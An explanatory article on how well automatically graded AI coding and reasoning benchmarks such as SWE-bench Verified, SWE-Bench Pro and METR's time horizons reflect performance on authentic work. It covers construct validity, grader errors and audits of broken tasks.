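# Validity of automatically scored AI benchmarks compared with evaluation on authentic work

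## What is being compared, and what does it mean for a score to be valid?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to measure and compare AI systems, and many public claims about what a new model can do are based on the scores. Often a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on it, and no person reads the work. Automatic scoring costs little and is easy to repeat, but it leaves open how much anyone can infer from a score about authentic work, meaning work that somebody needed done and that its users judge by their own standards.

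The alternative is to evaluate AI systems on authentic work. Researchers can show a system's output to the experts who would have to accept it, watch professionals use the system in their jobs, or deploy it in a live setting. These methods cost more and are harder to repeat, so it is useful to know when a benchmark score can substitute for them. Software engineering is the best field for studying this, because the same code can be both run through automated tests and reviewed by the people responsible for the project.

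*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric (the scoring rule) that together represent a "phenomenon", usually some ability. In its example, GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, the task is to answer the problems, the metric is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody needs these particular problems solved, so the score matters only as evidence of that reasoning.

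### How a software project takes in a change

A project keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files and the history of every change to them. Many repositories are public on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug can open an issue there, a ticket describing the problem. Someone who wants to fix it writes a patch, a file listing the lines to remove and add, and submits it as a pull request, which is a proposal to change the code. The maintainers, who decide what enters the codebase, read the proposal, sometimes ask for revisions, and merge it into the project or reject it.

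A test is a small program that runs part of a project's code and checks the result. SymPy, a computer algebra project, requires every pull request to pass all tests before anyone can merge it, and SymPy's *Writing Tests* also asks for a new test with each bug fix. Automatic checking is therefore a normal part of authentic software work, although a maintainer still has to want the change.

An agent is a language model that acts in steps: it runs a command, reads the output and chooses what to do next. The model itself only produces text, so other software has to carry out the commands and feed back the results. That software is the scaffold, which also supplies the model's instructions and memory. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe one scaffold, SWE-Agent, with a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, a search tool, and an editor that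 checks code for errors. A benchmark score therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together. The main leaderboard of SWE-bench, the benchmark followed below, compares whole systems of this kind, and its organisers keep a separate "Bash Only" comparison for people who want to compare the models. (Bash is a standard command line.)

### One benchmark item from start to finish

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests with and without the human fix and required at least one test to go from failing to passing. They also removed items whose tests called functions newly named in the fix, since nobody else could guess the names. This left 2,294 items.

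SWE-bench Verified is a 500-item subset of SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 of the original items. Three people rated each item from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed an item if even one rating was 2 or higher.

One item that survived comes from Astropy, a library of astronomy software, and starts with a user's complaint about QDP files. QDP, short for "Quick and Dandy Plot", is a plain-text table format that people often type by hand. A line such as READ SERR 1 2 declares that certain columns come with error values. The user had written the line in lower case, and Astropy stopped with the message "Unrecognized QDP line". The original QDP program ignores case, so the user asked for Astropy to do the same and supplied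 a two-line file that reproduced the crash.

The human fix changed two lines of code. One change makes Astropy ignore case when it identifies the type of each line. The other concerns missing values, which a QDP file marks with the word NO, according to Astropy's *QDP* documentation. Astropy had recognised the word only in capitals. After the fix, it accepts any mixture of upper and lower case, as *SWE-ABS* (2026) explains. The user's issue never mentions NO. *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair* (2026) uses this issue as an example of a bug report that omits details needed for a complete repair.

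For each item, SWE-bench stores the issue text, a pointer to the repository as it stood before the fix, the human patch (the reference solution), the human's changes to the tests, and two lists of tests to run. The agent receives only the issue text and the old repository.

The next steps vary slightly depending on who runs the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that now labels the benchmark "Flawed", describes its procedure in *SWE-bench Verified*. The agent works in a sealed-off computing environment with no network access. Epoch deletes any repository history later than the issue, because it contains the human fix and the agent could look it up. The prompt contains the issue, the available tools, a limit on how much text the model may read and write, and an instruction to leave the tests alone. The agent then takes one action at a time, receiving the output of each before taking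 the next, until it submits its work or reaches the limit.

The grader takes a fresh copy of the old repository, adds the human's test changes, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. They come in two groups:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in. They check whether the patch solves the problem. The Astropy item has one.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work. The Astropy item has eight.

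All nine tests must pass, and a test missing from the output counts as a failure. The benchmark score is the percentage of items on which a system passes every test.

Three attempts at the Astropy item illustrate this. In the first, from 2023, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, the relevant file but no means of running the code. Claude 2 found the pattern that recognises commands and changed its capitals to small letters, which would make Astropy accept the user's file but reject files with commands in capitals. The patch failed the new test and some of the old ones.

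*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports the other two attempts, one from an early checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) and one from a late checkpoint. The early agent made the command pattern ignore case, ran the tests already in the repository, saw all eight pass, and submitted. It scored 8 out of 9, which is a fail. The late agent extended the change to line classification and missing values, and passed all nine.

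The early agent's attempt is hard to judge. It addressed the user's complaint about lower-case commands but left the same fault in the handling of NO, which the user had not mentioned. A strict reviewer might say that a competent programmer would have read the surrounding code and noticed it, while a more lenient one might say the agent did what the issue asked. The grader gives the attempt zero either way, and whether that zero is evidence of poor programming is a question about validity.

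### Validity and reliability

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology. Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman first formulated the idea in the early 1950s, while serving on an American Psychological Association committee that was working out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a psychological test. Cronbach and Meehl then treated it in full in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as an attribute that we suppose people have and expect to show up in their test performance.

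Their example is a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using the test to predict sweaty palms requires no interpretation. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, other interpretations become possible. The test might measure academic ambition, for example, in which case the results should differ when the threat is to the students' money instead. The researcher has to check which interpretation the evidence supports.

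The same step occurs with code when someone concludes that a system is a capable software engineer because it resolved 300 of 500 items. That conclusion is about a construct, not just the 500 items, and the score has other possible explanations. The model might remember the human fixes from its training data, or the items might be unusually tidy. Testing more items of the same kind would not settle which explanation is right.

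Several narrower terms cover particular ways in which a test can be good or bad evidence.

A benchmark has **content validity** if its items are a fair sample of the whole domain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a benchmark made only of AIME questions leaves out arithmetic with large numbers.

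A score has **predictive validity** if it forecasts a later result that matters. Cronbach and Meehl note that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a test with blocks may predict something the employer does care about. Similarly, a benchmark's scores may forecast who or what does a job well even if its tasks look nothing like that job.

**Ecological validity**, in current usage, is how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble those of real use. A clinician who wants to know whether a patient with a brain injury can cope at home might set an abstract puzzle or watch the patient buy food at a supermarket. The supermarket task has more ecological validity, but one has to measure separately whether it also better predicts how the patient will cope.

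All of these differ from reliability, which is the consistency of repeated measurements. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but gives the wrong weight. Automatic graders tend to be reliable. If the tests are stable, the same patch gets the same verdict each time, whereas two maintainers may disagree about it. That consistency is a real advantage, but the verdict can still be wrong every time.

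Maintainers' judgements of a patch may be no more valid than the tests. Cronbach and Meehl write that sometimes "the criterion is no more valid than the test", and one of their examples is temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved far more consistent and fit a good physical theory, and today nobody would correct its reading by touch. A test can likewise become more trustworthy than the judgement first used to validate it. So when tests and maintainers disagree about a patch, one has to find out why before deciding which to believe.

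### Four meanings of "realistic"

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s to mean the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object it indicates. For instance, the size of an image on the retina is a cue to the size of the thing seen, and its ecological validity measures how good a cue it is. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace how the term became a general word for resemblance to real life. They think it is now too vague to be useful, and that researchers should name the particular context they care about. A laboratory room, for example, is a good place to study how children react to a strange situation but not how they behave at home.

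That advice also applies to AI benchmarks, where "realistic" and "real-world" can refer to at least four things: where the task came from, how much context the system gets, who or what grades the result, and whether the result has consequences. The SWE-bench paper's title asks whether language models can "Resolve Real-World GitHub Issues". The issues are authentic, but a program grades each patch, and the patch is not used afterwards. A designer can change any of these four aspects independently, so a test can be realistic in one and artificial in the others.

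A task's origin is separate from its setting and how it is scored. Someone could change only the origin by planting an invented bug in Astropy, writing an issue about it, and using the same scaffold and the same kind of tests as for a real bug. An authentic task can also have an artificial setting. Bean and colleagues mention a benchmark of shopping tasks that researchers collected from real people and that models carry out on a mock website.

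The context given to models also varies. Jimenez and colleagues gave models the same issues with different selections of code. In one version, a search program picked the files by matching words. In the "oracle" version, the model got only the files that the human fix had edited. In a third, it got those files with everything hidden except the edited lines and 15 lines on either side. An engineer starting on the issue would not know which files to edit, so this help makes the test less realistic.

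*SWE-DIVE* (2026) changes the context in another way, by putting a simulated user between the issue and the agent. Two versions of a different Astropy item contain the same bug. In one, the user is vague and approves the work with "Looks fine to me." In the other, the user is an expert who names the function to inspect first and later tells the agent to undo a stray change to a configuration file.

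The nine tests are only one way to grade a patch for the Astropy issue. A model judge (a language model used as the grader), an outside expert with a rubric (a written list of criteria), or Astropy's own maintainers could grade the same patch. The human fix went to the maintainers, who merged it. SWE-bench keeps the authentic issue but replaces the maintainers with a program. Conversely, a panel of experts can grade an invented exercise.

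Consequences are the easiest of the four to overlook. When Astropy's maintainers merged the human fix, they took on the job of keeping it working, and people who read QDP files with Astropy came to depend on it. A benchmark run produces only a score for the agent's patch, which no astronomer ever uses. Consequences can differ even when the task, context and grader are the same. A maintainer may well read a patch more carefully as a live pull request, when they would have to maintain the code for years if they merged it, than in a study, when they know the same patch will never enter the project.

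## What do automatic scores measure well, and how has that been shown?

Automatic scoring works best for comparisons. Every system attempts the same items under the same rules, and anyone who has the files can repeat the run. It also works at a large scale. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the organisers of the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, had put 4,576 models through six benchmarks with the same public code by the time it closed in March 2025. Kearns analysed 5,511 questions from one of those benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard. Across all the models, those questions alone amount to about 25 million answers, far more than any panel of experts could mark.

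A fixed benchmark also allows comparisons over time, because researchers can give this year's model the same test as last year's. These comparisons stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right.

### How precise is a score?

If a benchmark's items are drawn at random from a large pool of similar tasks, the score of a system that solves a share p of n items has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to random sampling, of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a system that scores 70% on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 66% to 74%.

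Scores from small samples are much less precise. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent on 18 real issues, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. The same formula gives a standard error of about 11 points and an interval from 16% to 60%. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

Comparing two systems on the same items is easier than this suggests. Suppose one solves 350 of 500 items and the other 360. The uncertainty in that 2-point gap depends on how many items exactly one of them solved. With 30 such items, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the second system is probably better. With 130, it is about 2.3 points, and the gap could easily be luck.

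Running the same items again adds less information than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at METR's data, in which each model attempts each task several times. If the attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Ten more runs on the same 18 issues would therefore mostly give information about those 18 issues. Related items cause a similar problem. SWE-bench draws on only 12 repositories, so the formula understates the uncertainty about Python projects in general.

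None of this shows that a benchmark is valid. Tests that wrongly pass one patch in ten would still do so in a benchmark with 50,000 items, even though its standard error would be 0.2 points.

### Tasks where the check is the goal

For a few kinds of task, an automatic score measures almost exactly what it is meant to measure. One example is finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8,051. The answer is 83 × 97, which anyone can check with one multiplication. When a number is hundreds of digits long, finding its factors can be extremely hard, but checking them is still easy and requires no expert judgment. The only thing left to get right is the grading rule, since a rule that allowed any two whole numbers would accept 1 × 8,051.

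Programs such as Lean can also check mathematical proofs. A mathematician or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and the program verifies that each step follows from the ones before. If the program accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, barring a bug in the checker. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

The twin prime conjecture shows how this can go wrong. The conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, like 11 and 13. Suppose someone formalises it as "above any number, there are primes p and q that differ by at most 2". This version doesn't require p and q to be different, so one can choose the same prime for both, and the statement follows from the old result that there are infinitely many primes. A checker would correctly accept the proof, even though it doesn't prove the conjecture.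 A person has to read the statement to catch this, but that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

The check is also less conclusive when the aim is to measure ability. A factorisation copied from a website is as good as any other to someone who needs the factors, but it doesn't show whether the system could have found them itself. A benchmark designer who wants to measure mathematical skill therefore has to consider what the model has already seen, even when answers can be checked.

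Multiplying two factors fully checks a factorization, but the tests for most software tasks are far less complete. The nine tests for the Astropy item, for example, run the program on only a few inputs.

### What benchmark designers offer as evidence

When passing the automatic check is not itself the goal, benchmark designers have to argue that the score measures what they say it does. Bean and colleagues studied how often designers make this argument. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for papers on language model benchmarks left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445. For each paper, a reviewer filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where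 its tasks came from, how it scored answers and what its authors claimed.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in plain language, while 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about made-up conversations. Exact matching against a stored answer contributed to the score in 81.3% of benchmarks, and human ratings contributed in 13.0%.

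Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although the basic calculation takes one line. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, a generous count because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The most desirable evidence, a comparison with a more realistic setting, appeared in 31.2%.

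These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability precisely and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Keep other skills, such as following a fussy output format, from affecting the score.
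3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks, and check their quality.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Test whether models have already seen the items, and keep some items secret.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty.
7. Study the wrong answers to find out whether they reflect a lack of the ability in question.
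8. Explain why the score supports the claim, with reference to real uses.

They try these out on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and suggest letting models answer with an expression for the grader to evaluate, because the problems require arithmetic as well as reasoning. They also note that models did noticeably worse on a fresh set of similar questions, probably because some had seen the originals. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that its validity is less clear when people cite it as evidence of "logical reasoning".

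### Estimating the ability behind the scores

If every benchmark has its own flaws, researchers can use many and look for what their scores have in common. If a mathematics benchmark measures mathematical ability, a model that does well on it should tend to do well on other mathematics benchmarks. Psychologists call this convergent validity. The scores should agree less with scores on a history quiz, which they call discriminant validity. Without this difference, there is no reason to speak of a specifically mathematical ability.

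In a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles. One subtask involves spotting sarcasm, and another involves tracking objects as they change hands. Models that did well on one subtask usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlations ranged from 0.11, between a sports subtask and a logic puzzle about liars, to 0.93, between two subtasks that both involve looking up attributes in a list.

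The standard tool for such data is a latent factor model, where "latent" means that nobody observes the factors directly. In its simplest form it is written

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's 19 scores, and f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, or factors. L is a table of weights, called loadings, that show how strongly each subtask depends on each factor. The error term, e, covers whatever is specific to one subtask, such as confusing wording. The researcher has only the scores, so a fitting procedure looks for the loadings and error sizes that best reproduce the correlations among them. Kearns chose five factors by comparing the data with random data of the same size.

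Factors are harder to interpret in language models than in people, because models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tend to do better at almost everything. A factor may therefore simply reflect model size. In Kearns's first fit, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared, and models' scores on it rose with size. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor, which they named "Artificial General Ability", but Kearns suspects that it mostly reflects model size.

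Kearns therefore changed the statistical model in two ways. First, an AI model's size now affects its abilities, and those abilities, plus error, produce its scores. Second, the link between ability and score is now an S-shaped curve, which suits multiple-choice questions because an AI model that guesses among four options still gets about 25%, and none can exceed 100%. In the new fit, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Based on the subtasks with the highest loadings, Kearns links the first factor to simple counting and parsing, the second to reasoning and a feel for language, and the third to keeping track of things over many steps.

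The S-shaped curve apparently broke up the dominant factor, although the thesis attributes this improvement largely to separating size from ability. A version with the curve but without size split the variation in almost the same way, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size did improve the fit on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity.

Kearns also tested how well the method predicts scores. For each of the 19 subtasks, it estimated models' abilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the held-out subtask, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that ignores measurement error and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637), but both beat size alone on all 19 subtasks. This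 is decent evidence that the scores contain information about what a model can do beyond what its size would predict.

Agreement of this kind shows that several tests measure something in common, but not that they measure the ability named in the title. All 19 subtasks are multiple-choice, and Kearns describes them as contrived, so skill at contrived multiple-choice questions would also produce agreement. Disagreement can be more informative. If two tests labelled as mathematical reasoning rank models very differently, and the scores are precise, at least one of the labels must be wrong or too broad.

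### How METR calculates a time horizon

A factor score has no natural unit, so it is unclear what a half-point gain in ability means in practice. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed measuring ability in human time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, regardless of how long the model takes.

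The current set has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic grader. METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to do it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which for 10 and 40 minutes would be 20. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

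Next, the model attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

where t is the human time in minutes, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how quickly success falls off with each doubling of task length. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when the chances are even.) The 50% horizon is the point where the right-hand side is zero, which is t = 2^(α/β).

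For example, if a model has a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts 65% success on one-hour tasks and 35% on four-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only about 24 minutes. That number may matter more to people who need reliable work.

A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently complete some two-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

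The great advantage of this scale is that it covers models that could never sensibly take the same test. GPT-2, from 2019, could barely write a coherent paragraph, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, and a benchmark that suits it would be useless for a model that writes complex programs. These are some estimates from 2026:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
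|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Between the two publications, METR fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated the figures for recent models. The fix lowered them by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

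The last interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, leaving few hard enough to show where its limit lay. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It next published a broader set of evaluations in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

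### How solid is the trend?

METR originally found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the January 2026 task set, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the older set.

METR's switch to new evaluation software also tested whether its method was repeatable. METR ran three models on the new tasks under both the old and new systems, and their time horizons hardly changed. GPT-4o's were 6 and 5 minutes, for example, and those of o3, a later OpenAI model, were 116 and 119 minutes. Changing the tasks had a much bigger effect, raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowering the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

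The human times are also a weak point, because METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting the humans' failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, as expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate. The check could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which might arise if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people.

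Nguyen and Fithian question METR's use of human time as the scale. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems directly from the results and compared it with the time the task takes humans. Longer tasks were harder over the whole range, but difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They also estimated each model's ability without using human time as the unit, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). I think this supports using the chart to rank models but calls for caution about taking the hours literally.

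### Does the time horizon carry over to ordinary work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that people share the chart widely, often suggesting that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. METR itself rejects the simplest version of this claim. It explains that an eight-hour horizon refers to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in eight hours, since the people it timed had no background in the project. The tasks are also "cleaner" than most jobs, which involve other people and results that no program can score.

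Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works, whether a mistake is irreversible, and whether the agent has to coordinate with others in real time. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. But models had improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that messiness delays progress without stopping it. However, even the messier tasks scored no higher than 8 out of 16, and the average was about 3. Kwa and colleagues rate writing a good research paper at 9 or more.

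Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, some capabilities were still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check. It also reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

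Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most direct case against extending the trend, comparing it with data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes inside those companies. At 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A weakness of the comparison is that the METR horizons were not measured. Others extrapolated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extrapolation and some from the difference between test tasks and real ones.

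A gap of that size would matter less if it stayed constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 131 days, real work would trail the benchmark by a little under two years. Naam argues that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company are too little to settle whether the gap is growing, but if it keeps growing, the delay is not fixed and the benchmark's growth rate cannot be used to forecast ordinary work.

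## How often does an automatic grader give the wrong verdict?

The scores in the previous section, including METR's time horizons, all depend on a program marking each attempt correctly. For code, the grader is meant to check functional correctness, which is whether a patch does what the task required, and not whether the code is readable or a maintainer would want it. Even by this narrow standard, graders sometimes pass incorrect answers (false positives) and fail correct ones (false negatives).

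### A bad patch that passed and good patches that fail

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example of a false positive, an incorrect patch that passed the benchmark's tests. The patch was for SymPy, a computer algebra project. A user who had turned off SymPy's automatic evaluation tried to create the point (1, 2) and got the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", because with evaluation off, SymPy's check for an imaginary part flagged every number. The human fix made the code test explicitly whether the imaginary part is zero. The patch written by CodeStory, an AI tool, skips the check when evaluation is off. This removes the user's error, but SymPy now also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because none of the benchmark's tests tried an imaginary coordinate with evaluation off.

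OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an item that can produce a false negative. It involves Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, which includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a codebase. A user filed an issue complaining that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code about what type a value should have. The human fix added a helper function, get_annotation, which the new tests import by name. That name does not appear in the issue. If a programmer solves the problem with a function called anything else, the test file crashes on the import line and the patch fails. Both the original SWE-bench filter and the later screening for SWE-bench Verified should have caught this item, but neither did.

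A few tests are wrong. SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages, includes a task from a project called flipt, in which the operator "is not one of" mistakenly did the same thing as "is one of". The task's tests were written before this bug was fixed. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* points out that the tests check whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4 and count "false" as the correct answer, so an agent has to reproduce the bug to pass.

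### What errors do to a score

Let c be the share of tasks that a system really solves, n the false-negative rate (the share of good answers that fail) and f the false-positive rate (the share of bad answers that pass). Then

observed pass rate = c(1 − n) + (1 − c)f

The first term is the share of answers that are good and pass, and the second is the share that are bad and pass. If c = 0.60, n = 0.05 and f = 0.15, the observed pass rate is 0.57 + 0.06 = 0.63. The score is only 3 percentage points too high, but nearly one in ten passes is a mistake. The two kinds of error partly cancel, so a score can be about right even when many verdicts are wrong.

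With the same error rates, the errors cancel exactly for a system that solves 75% of the tasks. Weaker systems get scores that are too high, and stronger ones get scores that are too low. A perfect system would score 95%. The errors also take up more and more of what is left near the top:

| Tasks really solved | Observed score | Failures that are grader mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 8% |
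| 80% | 79% | 19% |
| 95% | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 94% | 85% |

A developer who studies the failures of a system that scores 60% will mostly find real weaknesses, but at 99%, most of the failures are good answers that the grader marked wrong. A new model that does better on them may just be better at guessing which answers the grader will accept.

Errors cluster on particular tasks, although the formula treats them as evenly spread. The get_annotation item fails almost every good answer, while other items pass almost anything. If 20% of a benchmark's items depend on details that the task doesn't give, a system that works only from the task should score about 80% at most. A system that scores 90% has probably got the missing details from somewhere else, for instance by seeing the human fixes in training. The score doesn't prove this, because a model can sometimes guess a function's name from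 the project's naming conventions.

### OpenAI drops two benchmarks

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, which was slow by the standards of the field. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 items (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

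Of the 138 items, 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, as with get_annotation. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three problems with the same function, but the benchmark's task description covered only one of them. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to items that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 items, or 16% of the full benchmark if the other 362 are sound, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. The audit also provides little evidence about false positives, because OpenAI chose the items for their failures, and finding bad answers that passed requires checking the passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a review of 150 recorded failures by agents that operate a computer, acknowledges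 the same limit.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, urged other developers to stop too, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the next day, describes using Claude to audit 100 random tasks from the new benchmark. The most common problem was tests that were too lenient. In one task, the agent had to let people join a web forum with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so neither checked that requirement.

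OpenAI's own audit of SWE-Bench Pro followed in July 2026, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter first read the prompts, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. It now advises developers to examine their results carefully and wants experienced programmers to write new benchmarks designed for testing models. The true share could be higher,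 since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

The best models' scores on these tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken tasks are too easy rather than too hard, so they don't lower the highest score a model could fairly get. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark mainly in that group, which leaves about 25% that is unfair to the agent and a fair maximum of about 75%. The same calculation for the agents' review gives a maximum of about 77%. The top score is above both, which is some evidence of leaked answers, but not strong evidence, because an agent may still pass a "broken" task with a lucky reading of the prompt.

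### How many accepted patches are wrong?

In a study in the research programme of the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, Wang and colleagues retested every patch that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three AI tools. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human pull request changed, so they ran all the project's other test files as well. They ignored failures that only concerned coding style, and ran the relevant tests 20 times on the human fix to exclude unstable ones.

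| Tool | Accepted patches | Failed the full tests | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 53.0% | 49.2% |

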